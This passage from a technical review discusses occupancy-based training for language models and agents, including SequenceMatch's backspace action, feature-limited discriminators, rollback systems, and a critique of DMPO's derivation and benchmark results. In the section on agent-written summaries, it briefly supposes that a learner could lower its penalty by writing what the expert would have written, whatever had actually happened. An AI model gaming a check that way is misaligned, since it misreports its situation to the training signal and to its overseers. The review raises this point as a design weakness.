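Cundy and Ermon changed both the divergence and the available actions. They treated text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. They then added a backspace action that deletes the last token. Deleting a wrong token restores the earlier text, so the states no longer form a tree, and a model that has made a mistake can rejoin the expert's path.

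They chose the backspace partly because it takes little compute. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results for every token it has read. Deleting the last token only requires discarding its results, whereas editing a token in the middle would require recomputing the results for every token after it.

The divergence they recommend compares the expert's occupancy measure $p$ with an equal mixture of $p$ and the learner's occupancy measure $q$:

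$$D_{\chi^2}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \frac{p+q}{2}\Big) = \sum\frac{(p-q)^2}{2(p+q)}.$$

It never exceeds 1, even if the learner does things the expert never did. In the shopping agent example, when the state is the page, it is 0.042 for the learner that buys the wrong product and 0.023 for the one that goes back.

As in IQ-Learn, a single function supplies both the policy and a reward $r$, so there is no second network to train. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, twice the mixture divergence equals

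$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[r^2]-\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r^2].$$

The best reward is $2(p-q)/(p+q)$, which is 2 for text only the expert writes and -2 for text only the learner writes. The last term, which penalises $r^2$ on the learner's own samples, matters most for recovery because it includes the states the learner reaches in the loss. The exact IQ-Learn objective did not do this for the verge in the car example.

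Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so the model also needs examples of how to use one. With a small probability at each position in the training text, Cundy and Ermon inserted a random token followed by a backspace. As with Pomerleau's shifted camera images, they created the mistakes themselves, so they knew the corrections. This introduces some bias, because stray tokens appear at random in the training text but not in the text the model generates.

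They tested the method on Llama-2-7B. Training began with the BC loss alone, then gradually shifted to a blended loss that gave BC a weight of 0.2. The learner's samples came from a store of 1,000 recent texts, so they didn't have to generate new ones at every step.

The first test was addition and subtraction in different number bases, with 5,000 training questions and 200 test questions. SequenceMatch was slightly more accurate than likelihood training on the original data. It also did better when mistakes and backspaces were inserted into the data, where its accuracy reached 85 to 90 percent. This roughly fits the tree argument, because a model trained without backspaces can't return to an earlier state, so a better divergence alone helps it little.

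Inserting wrong digits, which resemble real errors, helped both SequenceMatch and likelihood training, while inserting random tokens helped SequenceMatch less and likelihood training not at all. Using the Jensen-Shannon divergence made training unstable and reached only 60 percent, so the mixture divergence was important in practice as well as in theory.

Cundy and Ermon tested whether the trained model could recover from mistakes by giving it four partial answers that began with wrong digits. The model deleted digits in all four. They report three correct final answers, but only two of the answers they print are correct.

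The second test was continuing text from web pages. MAUVE measures how closely the distribution of generated text resembles that of human text, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 |
| Likelihood, with backspaces in the data | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 |
| Likelihood plus a penalty on repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 |
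| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 |

Adding backspaces to the data did not help by itself, so the loss must account for some of the improvement. The table has no row for the new loss without backspaces, which would show how much the loss achieves on a tree. A simple repetition penalty also scored within the margin of error of SequenceMatch, though it would make no sense for arithmetic, where repeated digits are often correct. SequenceMatch had the worst perplexity, which is expected because it was the only method in the table trained mainly to optimize something other than perplexity.

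Results on other tasks were mixed. On English-to-French translation, SequenceMatch scored 37 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 31 for likelihood training, but with an error margin of 4. Models trained with SequenceMatch answered 53 to 56 percent of multiplication questions correctly, compared with 49 percent for likelihood training. On prime factorisation, no method got above 8 percent. SequenceMatch training took over five times as long as likelihood training on texts of 1,024 tokens, and less than twice as long on short arithmetic problems.

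Some of the published samples show how limited this kind of recovery is. The researchers added the random word "operations" to the end of a news story about a possible recount, and the model continued with a quotation from an "operations manager" instead of deleting the word. In another sample, the model deleted a stray character from an opinion column about Barack Obama, then continued with text about a concert by the K-pop group BIGBANG. Deleting a token restores the earlier text, but the model still has to detect the mistake and then generate a better continuation.

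SequenceMatch is the clearest demonstration that occupancy matching can help a language model once the model can revisit states, but its setting is very different from that of an agent fixing a bug. In text generation, the text is the whole environment, so deleting a word leaves no trace of it. An agent that deletes a command from its transcript has not undone the command's effects. In the earlier experiments with cleaned histories, agents did worse when their transcript omitted an error that still existed in the environment.

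### Letting a discriminator ignore differences

A training method can also keep the transcript unchanged but compare agents by a coarser description of it. An agent that leaves the expert's path can then return to it, for the purposes of the penalty, by reaching a transcript with the same description as one of the expert's.

A learned discriminator has limited size and training data, so it tends to give similar scores to similar-looking transcripts. It may score a run with one corrected wrong click almost as highly as a clean run. But the wrong click is still in the text, and the discriminator may learn to detect it, especially if it is a stronger one. How much the learner gains from recovering therefore depends on which errors the discriminator fails to detect.

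Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, control this by giving the discriminator only eight numbers per answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five proportions describing the topic, and the length. The discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it can detect differences only in the averages of those quantities. Wiliński and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish many different answers, and that the learner matches the expert only on properties the features capture.

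One experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or for children. After supervised fine-tuning, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of the original model 79.0 percent of the time, excluding ties. Further training against the discriminator raised this to 85.8 percent, while directly optimising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8 percent. Matching the expert's pattern of features therefore worked better than maximising two of them.

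These were single answers to prompts, so the learner had no earlier mistakes to recover from, and we can infer little about covariate shift from the gain. But the experiment shows that matching a few well-chosen features can improve on supervised fine-tuning. For a coding agent, the features might include whether the tests pass and how many files differ from the original. The constraint would then penalize the agent only slightly for a detour that ends with the project back in order.

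Reading the full text has risks too. Wiliński and colleagues report that in Damani and colleagues (2026), discriminators given complete stories exploited the stories' length and destabilised training, while discriminators given summaries were more stable.

### Using the environment's condition as the state

For many tasks, the natural coarse description is the condition of the environment, such as the current web page or the contents of a database. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats this condition as hidden from the agent, but a training system often runs the environment and can inspect its condition directly.

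The agent can still choose actions from the full transcript while the training method calculates the penalty from the environment's condition. The penalty would then encourage a shopping agent to return to the results page, and the agent could still remember which product was wrong.

Reinforcement learning researchers already merge states in this way, for a different purpose. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), an agent attempts the same task several times, and the training method compares the actions taken in each environment state that recurs across the attempts to find out which led to better results. States recur often enough, for instance in the shopping benchmark WebShop, that the method can find them with a lookup table and needs no extra rollouts.

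Exact matches are harder to find when observations are free text. *STAPO* (2026) matches structured observations exactly and text by similarity. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps each transcript to a shared state to compare attempts, but updates the policy on the original transcripts. An occupancy penalty would need the same separation.

These three methods use merged states to decide which actions deserve credit for a success, and none of them penalises the learner for visiting different states from an expert. They show that merging takes little compute and that states recur in real agent tasks, at least among attempts at the same task. An occupancy constraint would need more overlap, because the learner's states would have to match the expert's.

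Merging can also combine transcripts that call for different next actions. For example, two agents may be on the same results page, but only one has already checked and rejected the first product. A penalty based only on the page would not stop that agent from repeatedly reopening the product, provided it visited each page about as often as the expert.

### Summaries written by the agent

An agent can write its own description of the situation when the environment has no convenient one. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a customer-service agent writes a short structured summary before every action, recording what the customer needs, what information is missing and what it has tried. The training method builds a key from the pending request, the list of details already known, and the type of result the last tool call returned. It groups turns with the same key, treating them as the same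 situation, and uses a group only if it includes turns from at least three of eight attempts.

Prompting alone got the agent to fill in all seven fields in 79 percent of turns, before reinforcement learning and without any training on the format.

A matching key doesn't mean that the summary is correct. This is tolerable when comparing actions, because turns with the same error in their summaries may still be comparable. It would be a more serious weakness in an occupancy constraint, because if the penalty depended on the summary, the learner could lower the penalty by writing what the expert would have written, whatever had happened to the customer's booking. It would be safer to have separate software produce the summary from the database.

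### Undoing actions

The remaining option is to let an agent actually undo its actions in the environment, as a backspace undoes typing. Several systems from 2026 do this. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that saves and restores snapshots of an agent's files and running programs. For changes to outside services, which it can't snapshot, the software records compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking. The paper reports that undoing mistakes and exploring alternatives improved task quality by up to 15 times, though a best case is weak evidence of the typical benefit. Letting users recover from an agent's errors added only 3 percent overhead.

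A transcript-based constraint requires restoring the agent's context as well as the environment, because the transcript would otherwise still record the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together, then adds a memory of the earlier attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

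The added lesson makes practical sense because an agent restored to exactly its earlier state has the same action probabilities as before. It is just as likely to repeat its mistake, and an agent that always picks its most likely action would repeat it every time. But the expert never produced a transcript with such a lesson in it, so the agent is still in a state the expert never visited. A training method would have to ignore the lesson when comparing states, or include expert transcripts that contain such lessons.

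Some actions cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows, which software can always roll back by truncating the context, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. In some cases the best remedy is a second action that leaves things acceptable but not as they were. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and gives payments and deletions as examples of effects an agent may need to reverse. An email sent to the wrong person cannot be unsent, however the state is defined, so training has to make the mistake itself less likely.

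## How DMPO turns an occupancy constraint into a training loss

Shi and colleagues derived Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), a training loss for language agents, from an occupancy constraint. It trains the agent on pairs of complete runs, one better than the other, and needs no discriminator or new rollouts during training. One step of the derivation is wrong, although a different argument leads to the same loss when the environment is predictable. The more serious doubts are about which policy the constraint ties the learner to and which states the loss covers.

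### Preference pairs and single-turn DPO

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$. A rater then prefers response $a^w$ to response $a^l$ with probability

$$p(a^w \succ a^l \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a^w) - r(s,a^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

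A response whose reward is 1 higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher wins 95 percent of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change these probabilities.

The older way to use such pairs is to fit a reward model to them, then raise the reward by reinforcement learning while an action constraint keeps the learner close to a reference model. When the task is a single response, the policy that best balances reward against the constraint has a known formula:

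$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The normaliser $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

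Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(s)$ is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, putting the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives a loss that needs only the pairs and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w \mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l \mid s)}\right)\right].$$

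A small $\beta$ lets the learner move far from the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the learner fits a reward difference of 1 by multiplying the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### From the constraint to the loss

In an agent task, a pair consists of two runs, $\tau^w$ and $\tau^l$, that start from the same instruction. After their first actions differ, the runs pass through different states with different values of $Z(s)$. Shi and colleagues conclude that the normaliser no longer cancels and that DPO is unsuited to tasks with several turns. They therefore replace the action constraint with an occupancy constraint and maximise

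$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi_\theta}}[r(s,a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^{\pi_\theta}\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big).$$

By analogy with the single-turn formula, they take the solution to be

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

An occupancy measure is one distribution over all state-action pairs, so the whole task now has a single $Z$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(d^{\pi^*}/d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}) + \beta\log Z$.

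Shi and colleagues then apply the Bradley-Terry model to the discounted rewards of the two runs. The reward for a run of $T$ turns includes $\beta\log Z$ multiplied by $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$. If the runs differ in length, these terms differ and don't cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. Length normalisation fixes this by dividing each run's discounted reward by its own sum of discount factors. Each run then contributes one $\beta\log Z$, and the two cancel.

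What remains is a ratio of occupancy measures at each turn. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, as in the derivation for transcripts, leaving the product of the policy ratios up to that turn. (The formula Shi and colleagues print for the occupancy measure omits the current action, but their final weights include it.) Collecting the terms for each action gives the DMPO loss:

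$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right)\right],$$

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

The table gives the weights $\phi$ for a run of five turns.

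| Turn | $\gamma \to 0$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma \to 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $t=1$ | 0 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| $t=2$ | 0 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| $t=3$ | 0 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| $t=4$ | 0 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

As $\gamma$ goes to 0, only the first action counts and the loss becomes single-turn DPO. As $\gamma$ goes to 1, the weight becomes $(T-t)/T$, the fraction of the run remaining, so early turns count for more even without discounting.

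### An optimum that no policy can reach

The formula for the optimal occupancy measure is wrong because it allows any distribution over state-action pairs, but an agent can only visit a state by taking actions that lead there.

Suppose a shopping agent opens one of two products in its first turn and buys it in its second, which is its last. Only buying the right product earns a reward. The reference model opens each product half the time. We leave out discounting, so each turn carries half the weight, and choose $\beta$ so that $e^{r/\beta} = 3$ for the rewarded purchase.

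| State and action | Reference | Claimed optimum | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, open right product | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.317 |
| Results, open wrong product | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| Right product's page, buy | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.317 |
| Wrong product's page, buy | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.183 |

Under the claimed optimum, the agent buys the right product three times as often as it opens it, which is impossible. The policy implied by this distribution is also useless, because it opens the two products equally often on the results page, the only place where the agent has a choice. The best attainable policy opens the right product 63 percent of the time.

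*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) gives the correct form of the optimum. It restricts the search to distributions in which visits to each state match the flow of visits into it. The exponent then contains the advantage of an action instead of its immediate reward. The advantage adds to that reward the expected value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so opening the right product gets credit for the purchase that follows. The paper proves this for average reward per turn and notes that the theory extends to discounted occupancy measures. But values differ from state to state, so the correct formula brings back the kind of state-dependent term that the occupancy constraint was supposed to remove.

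Shi and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that the claimed optimum may be unattainable because each new state contains the previous one. They write that, in general, no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments, and that their loss "serves as a good approximation". They add that it is exact in many cases but do not identify those cases.

### Ordinary DPO over several turns

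The state-dependent terms turn out to be less of an obstacle than Shi and colleagues suggest. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO for sequences of actions while keeping the ordinary action constraint. Let $V(s)$ be the best total that a policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards, counting both rewards and penalties. It plays the part of $\beta\log Z(s)$. If the environment is deterministic, the optimal policy satisfies, at every turn,

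$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Adding these equations over a complete run makes almost all the values disappear. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value after the last turn is zero. This leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

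Two runs from the same instruction share $V(s_0)$, so it cancels just as $Z(s)$ does in the single-turn case. The result is DPO applied to whole runs, which may differ in length, with a weight of 1 on every turn. In the two-turn shopping task, this loss gives a policy that opens the right product 75 percent of the time, which is the correct optimum under an action constraint.

Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as an action, and appending a token to a text is always deterministic. An agent also receives replies from tools and websites. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, include these replies and find that one extra term survives:

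$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

This term measures how lucky the run was in the replies it got. For a code interpreter that always returns the same output for the same program, the term is zero and the loss is exact. When the replies come from a person or another language model, the term generally isn't zero, and Xiong and colleagues warn that the loss is then biased.

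The bias appears when one search finds an item worth 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while another always finds an item worth 1. Both have the same expected reward, so a learner whose reference model chooses each search half the time should keep doing so. But under the Bradley-Terry model, raters comparing individual runs prefer the safe search 66 percent of the time, because the risky one usually finds nothing. With $\beta = 1$ and plenty of data, DPO over whole runs would therefore teach the learner to choose the safe search 66 percent of the time. DMPO would do the same, because the search is the first turn and has a weight of 1 in both losses.

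Some methods can handle random replies, but they give up some of DPO's simplicity. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the extra term. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner hold conversations and estimate the long-term value of each action. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) compares short segments of runs and reweights them by how likely the current policy is to produce them.

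The claim that DPO cannot be justified over several turns is therefore too strong, though it is still made. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteCoder-Terminal*, call standard DPO mathematically suboptimal for multi-turn tasks because it treats the whole sequence as a single step. The original derivation does, but the later ones reach the same sum of log-ratios without that assumption. They do require deterministic transitions, as Assmus and colleagues point out. Shi and colleagues' task definition meets this requirement, since it maps each state and action to one next state.

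### A better derivation of DMPO

The same telescoping argument also rescues DMPO. When the state is the whole transcript, the occupancy constraint equals a sum of action penalties with weights $\phi(t,T)$, as the previous section showed. Putting those weights into the argument, and weighting the rewards as the occupancy measure does, gives

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

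The left side is the length-normalised reward that Shi and colleagues use in the Bradley-Terry model. The DMPO loss is therefore exact for their original objective when runs have equal length and the environment is deterministic. In the shopping task, the loss leads to the attainable optimum of 63 percent, although the formula they derived it from does not.

DMPO and whole-run DPO are each exact for their own constraint when replies are predictable, and random replies can bias both. They differ in how strongly the constraint acts on each turn. DMPO's early-turn weighting is principled because it follows from the occupancy constraint, but that doesn't make an occupancy constraint the better choice. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary action penalties, added up over the states the learner visits, equal the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete runs, even if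 the environment is random. The ordinary constraint therefore also depends on which states the learner visits, but it counts each action only once.

### Length normalisation

Length normalisation has a weaker justification. It removes a leftover multiple of $\log Z$, but that term comes from the faulty formula and does not appear in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) also object in *SDPO* that Shi and colleagues introduced the normalisation without a proof.

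Their other objection, that DMPO counts the discount factor twice, seems mistaken. The factor $\gamma^t$ appears in both occupancy measures and cancels in their ratio, so it enters only once, through the discounted reward. Ma and colleagues' own derivation starts from the same unattainable optimum. They make the two segments in a pair equally long so that $Z$ cancels, and arrive at a loss that weights all turns equally, although substituting their occupancy formula would give earlier turns more weight. The telescoping argument is an easier way to justify their loss, at least when the segments run to the end of the task.

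They do have some evidence that length matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated social conversations, such as negotiations, and tested it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of similar conversations in different scenarios. Training collapsed when the losing segment had three turns and the winning one had one, and also when they had five and three. They blame the uncancelled normaliser. A simpler explanation may be that when losing turns outnumber winning ones, the learner can reduce the loss by making both less likely. But unequal lengths weren't always harmful. When each segment ran from the first error to the end of the conversation, the average goal score in conversations between two copies of the agent rose from 7.81 after BC to 8.19, on a scale of 0 to 10. With equal segments chosen by GPT-4o, it reached 8.56.

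The normalisation in DMPO is also only partial, because longer runs still get more total weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights add up to 2.8 in a five-turn run and 7.2 in a 20-turn run. The gap is smaller than in whole-run DPO, where the totals are 5 and 20. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes DMPO as length-normalised DPO over runs, which could be misread as meaning that every run gets the same total weight.

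Because DMPO weights actions using each run's own length, it can make an action less likely even when the successful agent took it too. Suppose the winning run takes five turns, the losing run takes 20, and their first five turns are identical. In whole-run DPO, the shared actions cancel. In DMPO, the fifth action has a weight of 0.16 in the winning run and 0.61 in the losing run, so training makes it less likely. Exact matches this long may be rare when each action includes written reasoning, but similar actions would be partly affected too because they share the same model parameters.

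A cleaner solution is to treat a finished run as waiting in its final state until a common horizon, which Xiong and colleagues mention for runs of different lengths. Both runs in a pair would then have the same weights, the shared actions would cancel, and normalising by each run's length would be unnecessary. Dividing by length may still make training more stable, but this is a practical reason that does not follow from the occupancy constraint.

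### The reference model is not the expert

Shi and colleagues argue that an occupancy constraint steers the learner back to the expert's path. In support, they cite earlier work on imitation, including papers by Xu and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues, in which the constraint keeps the learner close to the expert.

In DMPO's objective, however, the constraint keeps the learner close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the BC-trained model, which itself drifts. If that model gets stuck in a loop on one task in ten, the constraint penalizes a learner that never loops but not one that behaves exactly like the model. Results about matching an expert therefore don't carry over to this constraint.

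The expert's influence comes from the pairs instead. Shi and colleagues use expert transcripts as the winning runs and the BC-trained model's own attempts as the losing ones. They state that the loss makes winning runs more likely and losing runs less likely, but the loss only requires the gap between them to widen. In a model that summarises Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues found that when DPO follows supervised fine-tuning, both responses in a pair often become less likely, with the worse one falling further. They explain that the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the reference model's own outputs is minus the forward KL from the reference model to the learner, so it is negative whenever the two differ.

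The point applies to DMPO because Shi and colleagues fine-tune the reference model on expert transcripts and also use expert transcripts as the winning runs. The better the reference model already imitates the expert, the more likely training is to lower the average probability of the expert's actions. This need not hurt performance if the probability moves to other good actions, but it does not pull the agent back towards the expert's path.

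### Fixed pairs and new states

The objective averages over states that the learner visits, but the loss uses a fixed set of pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that offline DPO training enforces the penalty only on responses like those in the data, so the reverse KL between the learner and the reference model can grow without limit elsewhere. That analysis concerns single responses, and the problem is probably worse for an agent because a changed action also changes the states that follow. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) identifies this as covariate shift in multi-turn conversations and proposes repeatedly generating new data from the current policy.

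DMPO's data is still broader than BC's. The losing runs come from a learner, so they include states that follow a learner's mistakes. In those states the loss mostly indicates what not to do. For each pair, the gradient is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t),$$

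with a larger multiplier when the learner currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Every action in the losing run carries a minus sign. This could discourage loops directly, since Shi and colleagues found that their BC-trained models tended to repeat actions or write meaningless words. But an agent that opened the wrong product, went back, and then ran out of turns would also become less likely to go back. Ma and colleagues make the same complaint about sound turns in failed conversations.

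A different choice of pairs can supply examples of recovery. Peng and colleagues, who used DMPO to train a command-line agent, ran their BC-trained model twice in each of 602 environments. They kept the pairs in which one run passed more of the task's checks, and used that run as the winner. Such a winner can include a mistake that the agent later repaired, and the loss then encourages the repair. Whole-run DPO would get the same benefit from these pairs, because the benefit comes from the data.

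Even these runs show only how the learner behaved before training. Xiong and colleagues collect new pairs from the current learner in every round. DMPO's loss would work with such pairs too, but the learner would then have to act in the environment between rounds, which the offline loss was designed to avoid.

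## Results of occupancy-based training on language models and agents

Agents trained with DMPO outperform those trained by behavioural cloning alone. Ordinary DPO helps almost as much, and the gap between the two is usually too small to measure on the benchmarks researchers have used. The two losses differ mainly in how strongly they constrain each turn, so comparing them comes closest to testing the occupancy constraint itself. Other methods match the expert's distribution using the learner's own samples. They have a stronger theoretical case for reducing covariate shift, but researchers have tried them mostly on single responses.

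### DMPO's original experiments

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in three text environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description and earns up to 1 point, depending on how well the purchase matches. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary-school science experiments and earns a fraction of a point for each subgoal. In ALFWorld, the game about household chores, it earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. ScienceWorld and ALFWorld each have "seen" test tasks, which resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" ones, which are less familiar.

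They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on expert transcripts, then had the resulting models attempt the training tasks. They paired the expert transcripts with these attempts, which served as the losing runs. The "noisy" pairs used attempts full of repeated actions or meaningless words, and the "clean" pairs used the rest.

The table gives average scores for Llama with clean pairs. ETO is a 2024 method that applies DPO to whole runs. The row for added successes shows the result of fine-tuning on the expert's transcripts plus the learner's own successful runs. Shi and colleagues took that row and the best-of-ten row from the paper that introduced ETO.

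| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| BC, best of ten attempts | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.576 |
| BC with added successes | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DMPO has the highest score in every column, but ETO achieves 96 percent of DMPO's improvement over BC on WebShop, 75 percent on seen ScienceWorld tasks and 89 percent on unseen ones. ETO collects new pairs over several rounds, so the two methods may not have trained on the same data.

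With noisy pairs, Shi and colleagues compared DMPO directly with DPO.

| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
| Mistral, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

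DMPO scores higher than DPO in eight of the ten comparisons, and its average lead over all ten is 0.006. The largest gap in the table favors DPO, on seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama. The results with noisy pairs favor DMPO more strongly in one respect, because DPO kept less of the improvement over BC. On WebShop, DPO raised Llama's score by only 0.010, compared with 0.035 for DMPO. There is no BC score for Mistral or for ALFWorld, so how much either loss helped there is unknown.

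### How much of the difference is noise

Shi and colleagues averaged their preference-training results over three random seeds and reported a spread mostly below 0.01. This spread captures variation between training runs but not variation from the choice of test tasks, which is probably the larger problem.

Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.7 have a standard deviation of at most 0.46 across tasks. The standard error of the mean over WebShop's 200 test tasks is therefore at most 0.032, and partial credit probably brings it closer to 0.02. Both methods attempt the same tasks, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the difference between their means has the same standard error as one mean alone.

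On this estimate, DMPO's lead of 0.003 over ETO on WebShop is about a tenth of a standard error. Its lead of 0.039 on seen ScienceWorld tasks is between one and two standard errors, which is suggestive at best. DPO's lead over DMPO on seen ALFWorld tasks is about six tasks out of 140, or one standard error, so it is not good evidence against DMPO either. DMPO's improvements over BC are better supported, at two to three standard errors on WebShop and about five or more on seen ScienceWorld tasks.

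Tuning may also have favoured DMPO. Shi and colleagues searched 90 combinations of nine $\beta$ values and ten $\gamma$ values. They describe no comparable search for DPO, which has no $\gamma$ to tune, and their list of datasets includes no validation set separate from the test tasks. If they chose settings by test score and all settings were equally good, the best of 90 would beat the best of nine by about one standard deviation of random variation between runs. If that standard deviation is around 0.005, tuning alone could account for most of DMPO's average lead with noisy pairs.

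### Discounting and run length

Both Llama and Mistral did best on WebShop with a smaller $\gamma$ when the pairs were noisy and a larger $\gamma$ when they were clean. Shi and colleagues explain that a small $\gamma$ gives less weight to the later turns of a losing run, which contain much of the noise.

This is plausible, but it is an odd recommendation for an occupancy constraint. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the lowest value tested, the agent's second action has a weight of about 0.1 and its third about 0.01. The loss then does little to train the agent's behaviour after a mistake, which the constraint was supposed to improve. The discount is also meant to describe how much later rewards matter in the task, but choosing it according to data quality uses it to filter noise instead.

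Shi and colleagues also divided the noisy ScienceWorld pairs into three equal groups by the length of the losing run and trained Mistral on each group. DPO's score fell quickly as the losing runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. They attribute DMPO's steadier score to length normalisation.

The early-turn weighting could produce the same result without the normalisation. In whole-run DPO, a losing run of 50 turns has ten times the total weight of one with five turns. With $\gamma = 0.1$, DMPO's weights add up to about 1.11 in both cases, because turns after the second add almost nothing. Shi and colleagues did not test the early-turn weights without normalisation, or normalisation with equal weights, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It still suggests that whole-run DPO handles long, messy failures badly, which is useful to anyone training on them.

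### Better first steps or better recovery?

Shi and colleagues infer from higher scores that DMPO reduces compounding errors. They did not measure how far the agents drifted from the expert, how often the agents made a first mistake, or how often they recovered from one. An agent that makes fewer mistakes can get the same average reward as one that recovers from more of them.

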